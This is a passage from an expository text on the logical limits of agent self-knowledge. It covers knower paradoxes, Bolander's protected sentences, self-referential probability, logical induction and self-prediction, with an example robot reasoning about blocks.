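The robot also needs a way to pick out the beliefs that concern a given block. Bolander's formula About(x, y) holds when x is the code of a sentence that contains the name y. A program can check this, so even a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove or refute each instance. The theory Bolander uses is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has addition and multiplication but no induction. The robot's record is the sentence

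φ: ∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬Kx).

Suppose the robot stores φ and accepts that whatever it knows is true. It can then reason as follows.

1. Kφ, because the robot has stored φ.
2. Kφ → φ, because what it knows is true.
3. φ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. About(⌜φ⌝, striped) → ¬Kφ, which is φ applied to its own code.
5. About(⌜φ⌝, striped), because the name "striped" occurs in φ.
6. ¬Kφ, from lines 4 and 5, which contradicts line 1.

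Nobody designed φ as a paradox. Like the earlier claim about the white block, it can be true until the robot stores it.

An agent can safely hold some beliefs about its own beliefs, but others become false when it adopts them. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, imagines an agent with exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe "I have only two beliefs", that belief is false because the agent now has three, whereas "I have at least two beliefs" would be true.

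### The knower sentence

A designer could simply forbid the robot to store φ. This would not be enough, because arithmetic supplies a worse sentence without anyone's help. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence κ for which Q proves

κ ↔ ¬Kκ.

So κ is equivalent to the statement that the robot does not know κ. Suppose the robot knows κ. Then κ is true, so the robot does not know it. This contradiction shows that the robot does not know κ. That statement is equivalent to κ, so we have proved κ. But if the robot can follow this short proof, it knows κ, which contradicts what we proved. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox, called the knower paradox, in 1960.

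The informal argument uses several assumptions about knowledge. Bolander lists the usual candidates and calls them reflection principles. Each is meant to hold for all sentences φ and χ.

- Truth: Kφ → φ. What the agent knows is true.
- Known truth: K(Kφ → φ). The agent knows each instance of Truth.
- Arithmetic: Kφ, whenever Q proves φ. This includes every theorem of logic.
- Closure: K(φ → χ) → (Kφ → Kχ). The agent knows what follows from what it knows.
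- Consistency: ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ). The agent never knows both a sentence and its negation.
- Positive introspection: Kφ → KKφ. If the agent knows something, it knows that it does.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not.

All of these except Truth are also plausible for an idealised agent's beliefs. Truth is the exception because the beliefs may be false. But each of the following sets is inconsistent with Q.

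| Result | What K stands for | Inconsistent set |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski | Truth, or knowledge that is both correct and complete | Kφ ↔ φ |
| Montague (1963) | Knowledge | Truth, Known truth, Arithmetic, Closure |
| Thomason (1980) | Belief | Known truth, Arithmetic, Closure, Consistency, Positive introspection |
| Bolander (2003) | Belief, with no claim that it is reliable | Arithmetic, Closure, Consistency, Positive introspection, Negative introspection |

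Tarski's case is the earlier result about truth predicates, interpreted as a limit on knowledge. It has not worried AI researchers much, since nobody expects a robot to know every truth. Montague's theorem is more troubling because its four principles assume much less. Bolander can give a shorter proof than Montague's because his Arithmetic principle covers all theorems of Q, whereas Montague's covered only the axioms.

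1. κ → ¬Kκ, which is half of the equivalence that Q proves.
2. Kκ → κ, by Truth.
3. ¬Kκ, from lines 1 and 2, since Kκ would imply κ and therefore ¬Kκ.
4. K(κ → ¬Kκ), from line 1 by Arithmetic.
5. K(Kκ → κ), by Known truth.
6. K¬Kκ, from lines 4 and 5. The inference from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is a matter of logic, so by Arithmetic the robot knows that it is valid, and Closure lets the robot use it.
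7. K(¬Kκ → κ), by Arithmetic, from the other half of the equivalence.
8. Kκ, from lines 6 and 7 by Closure, which contradicts line 3.

Lines 4 to 6 repeat lines 1 to 3 inside the robot's knowledge. We reason about the robot first, and then the robot reasons about itself in the same way.

Richmond Thomason's theorem follows from lines 4 to 8, which do not use Truth and so also apply to an agent with false beliefs. By these lines, the agent believes κ and also believes that it does not believe κ. By Positive introspection, it believes that it does believe κ. The last two beliefs contradict each other, which violates Consistency.

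A cautious designer might next drop Known truth, since a robot need not believe that all its beliefs are true. Bolander's own theorem shows that this does not help if the robot has perfect introspection, meaning both Positive and Negative introspection. Such a robot may be ignorant about the blocks, but it can always tell whether it believes a given sentence. Suppose it believes κ. It believes κ → ¬Kκ by Arithmetic, so by Closure it believes ¬Kκ. By Positive introspection it also believes Kκ, which Consistency rules out. So it does not believe κ, and by Negative introspection it believes ¬Kκ. But it also believes ¬Kκ → κ by Arithmetic, so by Closure it believes κ, which is a contradiction.

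How much this matters depends on what "believes" means. If it means "has stored", a real robot violates Closure anyway, because it has not stored every consequence of its beliefs. If it means "can derive", a consistent robot that knows arithmetic could not satisfy Negative introspection anyway, because no program can recognise every sentence that the robot will never derive. Montague's and Thomason's sets of principles do not include Negative introspection, so they are harder to dismiss.

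The proof-based agents described earlier avoid these contradictions by giving up some of the principles. If K means "provable in Peano Arithmetic", they keep Arithmetic, Closure and Positive introspection, but lose Truth by Löb's theorem and Consistency by Gödel's second theorem.

### Limiting the sentences that the principles cover

All the proofs in the table apply the principles to κ or to sentences built from it. In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed keeping the principles but applying them only to a class of safe sentences. The robot can still write sentences outside the class, including κ, but Truth, Closure and the other principles don't apply to them.

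Des Rivières and Levesque call the safe sentences regular. Any atomic formula without K is regular, and so is anything built from regular formulas with "not", "and" and "all". If φ is regular, so is Kφ. In a regular sentence, K therefore always applies to the code of a particular regular sentence, never to a variable. They proved that Montague's and Thomason's sets are each consistent when restricted to regular sentences.

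The sentence "I do not know that the striped block is on the white block" is regular, but the robot's record φ is not, because it contains Kx. No regular sentence quantifies over beliefs. Bolander observes that every regular sentence has a counterpart in the language with a modal operator, so a robot limited to regular sentences gains nothing from having a belief predicate.

In 1998, Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus tried to add quantification over beliefs. They introduced variables for sentences, a symbol P meant to pick out the sentences, and a symbol T meant to pick out the true ones. They restricted every quantifier over these variables with the condition P, as in "for every X, if P(X), then the system utters X only if it believes that X is true". They proved that the Montague and Thomason sets remain consistent for the larger class that includes these quantified sentences.

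Bolander objects that Morreau and Kraus's axioms allow P to be empty. If it is, every claim that begins "for every X, if P(X)" is trivially true, and the new theorem follows almost immediately from the older one. Morreau and Kraus did not intend this, and P is not empty in the model they construct. The objection therefore applies to the theorem as stated, and their construction may well show more than the theorem does.

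Bolander's own first extension uses "grounded" sentences, which do not contain Kx for any variable x. This definition resembles that of a regular sentence but allows more, because a code is just a number. The record φ is not grounded because it contains Kx, but Kφ, which means that the robot knows φ, is grounded because it contains only the code of φ. Bolander's first main theorem is that Q remains consistent when we add all the principles in the list, and even Tarski's schema Kφ ↔ φ, as long as they apply only to grounded sentences.

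To prove it, he draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences that its truth depends on. A conjunction has arrows to its two parts, a claim about everything has arrows to all its instances, and Kφ has an arrow to φ. A sentence is self-referential if following the arrows from it can lead back to it. For the robot's record, the arrows lead from φ to the instance about φ's code, then to Kφ, and then back to φ.

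If every path through the graph ends, we can assign truth values by working back from the ends, giving Kφ the same value as φ. Most arrows lead to a simpler sentence, so only the arrows from Kφ to φ can make a path endless. Bolander shows that any endless path must keep using the ones that lead to ungrounded sentences. If the principles don't cover ungrounded sentences, the proof doesn't need those arrows, and without them every path ends.

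The robot with the striped block gains little. It can store φ without contradiction because line 2 of the derivation, Kφ → φ, is no longer available. But without that line, it also cannot use φ to reach the conclusion it needed, that it does not know whether the striped block is on the floor.

### Repairing the robot's record

A better repair starts from what the robot meant. When it records that it knows nothing about the striped block, it presumably means that it knows no facts about the block itself, and is not counting facts about its own knowledge. Bolander calls a sentence objective if it does not contain K. The new record is

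∀x (About(x, striped) ∧ Obj(x) → ¬Kx),

where Obj(x) picks out the objective sentences. The record contains K, so it is not objective, and applying it to its own code now yields nothing.

But the new record is false for another reason. "The striped block is on the floor or it is not on the floor" is an objective sentence that contains the name "striped", and the robot knows it by Arithmetic because it is a theorem of logic. Any robot that knows logic knows countless trivial facts about every block it can name.

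Bolander therefore adds a second restriction, to literals. A literal is an atomic sentence, such as "the striped block is on the floor", or the negation of one. The robot can now conclude that it knows neither that the striped block is on the floor nor that the block is not on the floor, and likewise for every other position, so it has a reason to ask.

The record still contradicts Arithmetic, because "striped = striped" is an objective literal that the robot knows as a theorem of logic. Limiting the record to literals about position, such as On(striped, floor) and its negation, removes this last contradiction.

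The final record could be true even if the robot has useful information about where a block is. Suppose the robot has been told that the striped block is either on the floor or on the white block. That statement is not a literal and does not imply one. A designer who wants the robot to search those two places before asking has to include more sentences in the record, but still leave out the theorems of logic.

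### Protected sentences and what they leave out

The repaired record contains Kx, so it is neither regular nor grounded. Bolander introduced a larger class to cover it. A sentence is protected if Kx occurs in it only inside parts of the form

∀x (α(x) → β(x)),

where α(x) picks out a set of regular sentences. In the robot's record, α(x) picks out literals about the striped block's position, all of which are regular. In the knower sentence, α(x) picks out κ itself, which is not regular, so κ is not protected.

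| Sentence | Regular | Grounded | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| I do not know that the striped block is on the white block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I know φ (the original record) | No | Yes | Yes |
| The original record φ | No | No | No |
| The repaired record, limited to position | No | No | Yes |
| No two of my beliefs contradict each other | No | No | No |
| No two of my regular beliefs contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
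| The knower sentence κ | No | No | No |

Bolander's second main theorem is that Q remains consistent if we add any of the principles, including Tarski's schema, for all protected sentences. The proof removes more arrows from the graph. If a sentence does not meet the condition α, Q can prove that it doesn't, so the instance for that sentence is true whatever the robot knows. Removing the arrow from that instance to K therefore doesn't change any truth value.

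The theorem covers only the principles and does not show that the robot can consistently add its record of ignorance to them. In Bolander's model, K agrees with truth on every protected sentence, so the robot knows where the striped block is and the record is false. Tarski's schema contradicts the record, because the block is either on the floor or not, and by the schema the robot would know which. The other principles do not have this consequence, but showing that they are consistent with the record takes a further argument. A natural one would use several possible worlds with the block in different places, so that the robot knows less than the whole truth.

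Protected sentences also cover much of what several robots need to say about each other. "Everything Sue knows about cool jazz, Bill knows too" is safe if "everything" is limited to regular sentences. A group has common knowledge of φ when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. A belief predicate can express this as a single claim about all sentences of the form "Ann knows that Bill knows that … φ". Bolander shows that this claim is protected exactly when φ is regular. Two robots can therefore reason about their common knowledge that they will both lift a crate at noon.

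The robot can reason with "No two of my regular beliefs contradict each other", but the theorem gives no guarantee for the unrestricted claim "No two of my beliefs contradict each other". For example, the robot's repaired record is protected but not regular, so a claim about all the robot's regular beliefs does not cover it. More generally, the robot can quantify over its beliefs about blocks and its beliefs about particular beliefs, but not over its beliefs that themselves quantify over beliefs. It also cannot use a general claim that its protected beliefs are consistent, because that claim is not protected.

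We also can't simply widen the definition. Bolander notes that the theorem fails if α(x) may pick out grounded sentences instead of regular ones, because a grounded sentence can contain an ungrounded one in coded form. A slightly more general diagonal lemma gives a sentence μ equivalent to ¬KKμ, which we can write as a claim about the single grounded sentence Kμ. Under the wider definition, μ would be protected, and Tarski's schema would make KKμ equivalent to Kμ and Kμ equivalent to μ. This would make μ equivalent to its own negation.

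Some consistent sets of instances are larger than the one Bolander found, and some must be maximal, meaning that adding any other instance would cause a contradiction. But Bolander cites a 1992 result by Vann McGee that no program can list all the members of a maximal set. A designer therefore has to choose a set that is large enough for the job.

### Other ways out

Logics that treat belief as a modal operator instead of a predicate are consistent, but only while their language is too weak to describe its own sentences. Perlis argues that operators are "on no firmer ground" than belief predicates once they can express as much about language. He thinks an intelligent agent has to be able to reason about changes to sentences, as in "If you had said 'John is here' instead of 'Mr. Smith is here', I would have understood". To express this in general, a language needs variables for expressions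 and a way to state the result of substituting one expression for another. The diagonal lemma also needs coding and substitution. With them, we can build a sentence κ equivalent to "it is not known that κ", where "known" is expressed by an operator K, and the proofs above still work.

Later work reached a similar conclusion by starting from the usual semantics for operators, possible-worlds semantics, where an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world accessible from its own. In 2003 Volker Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Philip Welch asked when a predicate can have such a semantics, and found that it cannot if every world is accessible from itself. That is the usual assumption for knowledge, and it would make all four of Montague's principles hold. Johannes Stern has since built theories of modal predicates on formal theories of truth, which already have ways of dealing with the liar paradox.

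**Using fewer principles** is the simplest remedy. Arithmetic and Closure are consistent by themselves and already useful. A robot that knows the dotted block is on the black one, and that no two blocks are on each other, can work out that the black block is not on the dotted one. But with only these principles, it cannot infer φ from "I know φ" or notice that it knows something.

**Tarski's levels of language** replace the single predicate K with a series K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. K₀ applies to sentences about blocks, K₁ also applies to sentences that contain K₀, and each later predicate applies to sentences that contain only earlier ones. The robot's record becomes "None of my level-0 beliefs concerns the striped block", which is itself a level-1 belief and so does not refute itself. The knower sentence for K₁ contains K₁, so K₁ does not apply to it. However, no predicate covers the beliefs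 at all levels, and someone has to assign the levels in advance. Saul Kripke pointed out in 1975 that this can be impossible. If Sue says that everything Bill says about the project is false, and Bill says the same of Sue, each statement would need a higher level than the other. Bolander's protected sentences are similarly divided into two levels, but use one predicate K for both.

**Partial truth** was Kripke's alternative. At first, no sentence that contains the truth predicate has a truth value. We then evaluate sentences in stages until nothing changes. "'The block is on the floor' is true" gets a value once "the block is on the floor" has one. Ordinary sentences about truth get a value at some stage, but "This sentence is not true" never does. We don't have to assign levels in advance, because a sentence's level is determined by the stage at which it gets a value. However, "κ or not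 κ" can fail to be true, so an agent that reasons this way cannot use all of classical logic. Bolander borrowed the term "grounded" from Kripke, and his proofs use the same construction by stages. In his theories, though, every sentence ends up either true or false, so the robot can still use classical logic.

**Weakened principles** keep classical logic and change the form of the rules. In 1985, Perlis proposed replacing "ψ is not true" with "the negation of ψ is true" wherever it appears on the right-hand side of Tarski's schema. For the liar sentence, the schema then yields only that it is true if and only if its negation is true, which is not a contradiction. But the theory no longer guarantees that exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true. **Paraconsistent logics**, which Graham Priest has defended, allow the contradiction but prevent it from implying every other sentence.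 The robot could then both know κ and not know it without concluding that every block is striped. But it would lose some everyday inferences, such as inferring "the block is on the table" from "the block is on the floor or on the table" and "the block is not on the floor".

An agent could also wait for a contradiction and then revise its beliefs. Bolander replies that it would still have to find out whether the contradiction came from a mistake or from a paradox. The agent should discard a wrong sensor reading, but if the contradiction came from reasoning about κ, there is no reading to discard, and the same argument will produce the contradiction again.

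Finally, the robot could date its beliefs. Perlis thinks that many of these difficulties arise because logicians treat a process of reasoning as one timeless set of beliefs, and he suggests that an agent can at best reason about all the beliefs it had at an earlier time. "At noon I had no beliefs about the striped block" is still true when the robot stores it a minute later, and it is just as good a reason to ask. But dates do not remove the knower paradox. If the robot can quantify over times, it can form a sentence equivalent to "At no time does the robot know this sentence." If the robot knew this sentence at some time, the sentence would be true, so the robot would not know it then. The robot therefore never knows the sentence, which is what the sentence says. But a robot that follows this argument knows the sentence from then on, which is a contradiction.

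## Can an agent assign consistent probabilities to its own beliefs?

So far the robot has either known a sentence or not known it. Most decisions also need degrees of belief, or credences, which are numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, the credences of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, and sentences that are certainly equivalent must have the same credence. Whether the robot can escape the paradoxes by giving the troublesome sentences intermediate credences depends on how precisely it knows its own credences.

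Suppose a supervisor can read the robot's credences. She promises to put the striped block on the shelf at noon exactly if the robot's credence at noon that she will do so is below 1/2, and the robot is certain that she will keep her promise. Let χ be the sentence "she will put the block on the shelf", and write P(φ) for the robot's credence in φ. Then the robot is certain that

χ ↔ P(⌜χ⌝) < 1/2.

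Suppose the robot knows its exact credence in χ. If that credence is below 1/2, say 0.3, the robot can work out that she will move the block, so its credence should be 1. If it is 1/2 or higher, say 0.7, the robot can work out that she won't, so its credence should be 0. This rule has no fixed point, meaning a credence that it leaves unchanged, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 without passing through the values in between.

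### Should the robot be incoherent?

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie argued that a rational agent may have to give up coherence in such cases. His argument is based on accuracy. A common way to measure a credence's error is to square its distance from 1 if the sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false. We can add up the errors of the robot's credences in χ and in its negation.

| Credence in χ | Credence in "not χ" | Is χ true? | Total error |
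|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

No coherent pair has a total error below 0.50. The last pair does, and its total error is lower than any other pair's, but its credences add up to 1.5.

Accuracy is also a standard argument *for* coherence, because for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones with less error whatever the facts are. Here the pair 0.25 and 0.75 has less error than 0.5 and 1 whether χ is true (1.125 against 1.25) or false (0.125 against 0.25). But this comparison holds the facts fixed. If the robot adopted 0.25, the supervisor would move the block and the robot's error would be 1.125. The disagreement is therefore about whether to judge credences by the facts as they are or by the facts that would result from adopting them.

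Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that Caie's way of judging accuracy has consequences that are harder to accept than incoherence, such as sometimes requiring an agent to doubt simple logical truths. Let θ be a sentence that is true if the robot's credence in θ is below 1/2, or if its credence in "θ or not θ" is at most 0.9. If the robot is certain of "θ or not θ", then θ behaves like χ and the robot's error is at least 0.25. If it lowers that credence to 0.9, θ becomes true and the robot can be certain of it, with a total error of only 0.01. The robot gains accuracy by changing the facts, but it has to doubt a tautology to do so. This seems a good reason to reject Caie's standard of accuracy before rejecting coherence.

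Campbell-Moore's own theory, in *How to express self-referential probability*, extends Kripke's partial truth to probabilities, so some claims about credences stay undetermined. For example, it can be settled that a credence is at least 0 and at most 1 without being settled that it is above 0 or below 1. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about a sentence like χ. Under either proposal, a designer still has to work out how a robot should decide how much to bet on where the block will be.

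Philosophers had already encountered a similar difficulty with people who learn that their own judgment is bad. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. The robot should give its camera's reports less weight if the camera is unreliable, and reverse them if the camera usually mistakes left for right.

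The robot can't treat its current opinions in the same way. Suppose it knows that its credence in some sentence is 0.7. It leans the wrong way only if the sentence is false, and a coherent robot gives that a probability of 0.3. This probability is at most 1/2 for any credence, so a coherent robot with exact self-knowledge can't think it more likely than not that it leans the wrong way. Egan and Elga prove bounds on how mistaken someone can reasonably believe they are about a subject. An agent that discovers it has been an anti-expert, meaning that its opinions on a subject tend to be wrong, should change those opinions until it is no longer an anti-expert.

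Given the supervisor's promise, the robot has no such opinion to move to. To be coherent and know its own credences exactly, it has to doubt the promise. For example, if the robot knows that its credence in χ is 1/2, the supervisor would break her promise by moving the block, so the robot must think she is as likely as not to break it.

In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) argues that it can be rational to believe oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases where the belief makes real people more rational. This is compatible with the calculation above, which assumes coherence and exact self-knowledge that people lack.

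### Knowing one's credences approximately

Giving up exact self-knowledge turns out to be enough. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed this in 2013 in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They require the robot to know its credences only to within open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

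if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The P outside the brackets is the robot's actual credence function, and the P inside is the symbol the robot uses to refer to it.

This condition still rules out 0.3 as a credence in χ, because the robot would be certain that its credence was between 0.2 and 0.4, hence below 1/2, hence that χ was true. Its credence in χ would then have to be 1. Similarly, the condition rules out 0.7, because the robot would be certain that χ was false. But if its credence is exactly 1/2, the condition makes the robot certain only that its credence lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. None of these intervals shows whether it is below 1/2. The robot can therefore assign 1/2 to both χ and the claim "my credence in χ is below 1/2", so the two credences match, as coherence requires. If the threshold in the promise were 0.8, the only possible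 credence would be 0.8.

We still have to show that a single credence function can satisfy the condition for all sentences at once. The proof starts with a consistent theory T about numbers and whatever else the robot reasons about, and adds the symbol P to T's language.

1. Let A be the set of coherent credence functions that give every axiom of T credence 1. A weighted average of two members of A is also in A, and so is the limit of any sequence of members.
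2. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of functions in A that describe P correctly. That is, P′ is in f(P) if P′ gives "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" credence 1 whenever P(φ) really lies between a and b.
3. The set f(P) is never empty. To find a member, take a structure in which T is true, let the symbol P stand for the actual function P, and give credence 1 to every sentence that is then true and 0 to the rest. Weighted averages of members of f(P) are also members.
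4. Suppose P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and that functions describing them correctly approach P′. Then P′ describes P correctly. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then Pₙ(φ) does too from some point on, so the functions that approach P′ are eventually all certain of it.
5. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that under these conditions some P is a member of f(P). This P describes itself correctly.

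Step 4 would fail for intervals that include their endpoints. For example, the numbers 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on all lie outside the interval from 0 to 1/2, but they approach 1/2, which the interval includes.

The robot can't know two important things about itself. The first is the exact value of its credence in χ. This credence is 1/2, but the robot assigns probability 1/2 to the false claim that it is below 1/2. For every rational number below 1/2, such as 0.49 or 0.499, the robot is also certain that its credence is higher. So it considers it possible that its credence is below 1/2 by an infinitesimal amount, one smaller than any positive fraction. First-order theories cannot rule out such numbers.

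It also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection condition. One instance of the condition is "if my credence in χ is below 1/2, then I am certain that it is below 1/2". Suppose the robot is certain that it gives equivalent sentences the same credence. Then it can see that if its credence in χ were below 1/2, its credence in the equivalent sentence "my credence in χ is below 1/2" would also be below 1/2, so it would not be certain of that sentence and the instance would be false. The robot gives credence 1/2 to the possibility that its credence in χ is below 1/2, so it gives the instance only 1/2, although the instance is true. This resembles Löb's theorem, where a theory can be sound without being able to prove the general principle that it is sound.

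MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language can contain its own probability function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate. In the published extract, Christiano and his co-authors object that Kripke's approach leaves many useful sentences about the language itself undefined, and that the language has no predicate to identify them. Their approach gives every sentence a probability. Paradoxical sentences may get intermediate values, but this matters little to an agent that is already uncertain about most claims.

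The reflection condition doesn't always determine those values. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse sentences such as "This sentence is probably true". If "probably" means with a credence above 1/2, the condition allows the robot to give this sentence a credence of 0, 1/2 or 1. The robot would be right whether it believed the sentence or disbelieved it. The condition excludes 0.3, because the robot would then be certain that the sentence was false, and 0.7, because it would be certain that the sentence was true.

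The existence proof also doesn't show how to compute the credences, and no program can compute them. A coherent P that gives the axioms of arithmetic credence 1 must give every theorem 1 and every refutable sentence 0, and no program that gives an answer for every sentence can separate the two. An agent with such a P could also fall into the procrastination paradox, in which it keeps postponing a task because it trusts its later self to do it.

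### Beliefs as market prices

An agent with limited time needs to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't worked out yet, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent agent must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore designed a method that starts out incoherent and improves as it runs.

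In this method, a program called a deductive process outputs new theorems each day, and the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. The price of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ that day. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Traders try to make money from the reasoner's mistakes. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its strategy for day n in at most p(n) steps, where p is some fixed polynomial, such as n².

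On any day, the theorems announced so far rule out some assignments of truth values and leave others open. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, judged by all the assignments still open on each day, never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose 50 cents on each share. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

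Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but neither φ nor ψ can be proved. A trader who buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the theorem is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in total, whichever of the two sentences is true.

Our example becomes a series of sentences, one for each day, where χₙ is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If a trader buys χₙ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or above, the reasoner can't set a price at which the trader does nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring the number of shares a trader buys or sells to vary continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then make no trade at some price in between.

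This makes it possible to construct a logical inductor. The construction for one trader starts with trial prices. It raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because this adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it cannot gain. A program can search for fractions close enough to these prices that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain to $1.

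The algorithm handles all efficient traders at once by giving each one a range of budgets and combining them into a single firm, with smaller weights for traders later in the list and for larger budgets. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. But the prices prevent the firm from gaining more than $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

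Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price statements about its own current prices accurately. The result covers any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write down, with bounds aₙ and bₙ computed efficiently from the prices. If Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, lies between the bounds by at least a small margin, then that day's price for the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is close to $1. If it lies outside them by at least a small margin, that price is close to $0. The margins and the errors both shrink towards zero as n grows. As in the 2013 theory, the inductor may be unsure about values right at the edge of an interval, but it can compute its prices.

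The theorem on paradoxical sentences concerns exactly this edge. For a threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, let χₙ be true exactly if Pₙ(χₙ) < p. Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n grows.

With p = 0.8, the price of χₙ on day n settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be slightly above or slightly below. Efficient traders would buy if they had reason to think the price was more than 80% likely to be below 80 cents, and sell if they had reason to think this was less than 80% likely. Each sentence is still either true or false, and the fraction that are true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. The dates help here, as they did in Perlis's proposal, because after day n the reasoner can compute what the price was and stop treating χₙ as uncertain.

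It also learns to trust its later beliefs. On day n, its credence in φₙ is close to the average credence that it expects to have on a chosen later day. The self-trust theorem is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the bar means "given that" and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". Suppose the robot has a low credence that a long calculation will return an even number. If it asks how likely this would be given that it will later have a credence above 0.95, the answer is at least about 0.95.

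The formula, read literally, would fail for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "my credence in this sentence next week will be below 1/2". If the robot supposes that its credence in φ next week will be 1/2 or more, then φ is false on that supposition, and the robot should give it a credence near 0. The actual theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. The robot can therefore give φ a credence near 0 if it supposes that its later credence will be exactly 1/2, and a credence of about 1/2 if it supposes that its later credence will be extremely close to 1/2.

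The inductor's trust in its theory of arithmetic is similar. On day n, an inductor based on Peano Arithmetic assigns a credence to the claim that no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, this credence approaches 1 as n grows. But the inductor's credence in the unrestricted claim "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, because the theory can neither prove nor refute it.

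Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust has practical limits, because the theorems describe the long-run behavior of a series of sentences, and an inductor may misjudge any particular one for a long time. No program can compute a bound on how long. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence, the day after which its probability would stay above 0.99 if it were provable, and likewise for 0.999 and every threshold closer to 1. The probability of an unprovable sentence stays away from 1 in the long run, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. By searching for a proof while also checking for a missed deadline, we could decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

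In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues write that the algorithm has an "abysmal runtime". It searches by brute force for both patterns and prices, and it cannot direct its computation toward the questions that matter for a decision. They suggest using a small collection of fast traders in a limited domain and replacing the search with standard approximation methods, but their theorems do not show how well this would work. A robot that has to act at noon could run the algorithm until then and still have no general way to tell whether its credences had settled.

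## Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

A robot that has to act at noon may need to know before noon what it will do. For example, if it is about to turn left, it should signal left. But the robot can still make a prediction about its turn true or false, unlike a prediction about the position of a block.

### Programs that do the opposite of a prediction

Let F be a program that is meant to predict which way any other program will turn at a fork. It takes the program's code as input and outputs "left" or "right". By the recursion theorem, there is a program C that does the following:

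1. Obtain my own code, c.
2. Run F on c.
3. Turn right if the output is "left", and left if it is "right".

If F gives an answer about C, the answer is wrong. If F runs forever, then so does C, and F has failed to predict that. Allowing F to output "never turns" doesn't help, because we can write C so that it then turns left. So no computable predictor is right about every program of this kind.

C is contrarian only towards F. A second predictor can run F on c, reverse the answer, and be right about C every time, although some other program will do the opposite of what the second predictor outputs. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) similarly claims that full information about a freely choosing agent and its situation will not always be enough to predict its action, even if the agent never chooses at random. The contrarian program is a clear example of this, provided the prediction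 is one of the inputs to the choice.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that if a robot always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, an accurate predictor can't tell it what it will do. If the robot sometimes does what it is told it will do, a predictor can steer it by choosing which self-fulfilling prediction to announce. But they note that the robot's designer chose how it responds to announcements, and can choose responses that work in the robot's favour.

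Simulating oneself leads to a different problem. Suppose a robot's decision takes n steps, which include simulating the whole decision and looking at the result. The simulation takes at least n steps and looking takes at least one more, so n would have to be at least n + 1. The robot therefore never finishes, even if it would simply copy the simulated robot's choice. A shortcut can avoid this. If the robot's program begins with "if the right-hand corridor is blocked, turn left", the robot can work out that it will turn left without simulating the rest. Shortcuts don't help against the contrarian program, because a faster F only makes C turn sooner.

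### The dispute about credences in one's own options

Most robots are not contrarian and take the corridor they judge better. Even so, some philosophers deny that an agent can have meaningful credences about its options while it is choosing between them. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi summed up the view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

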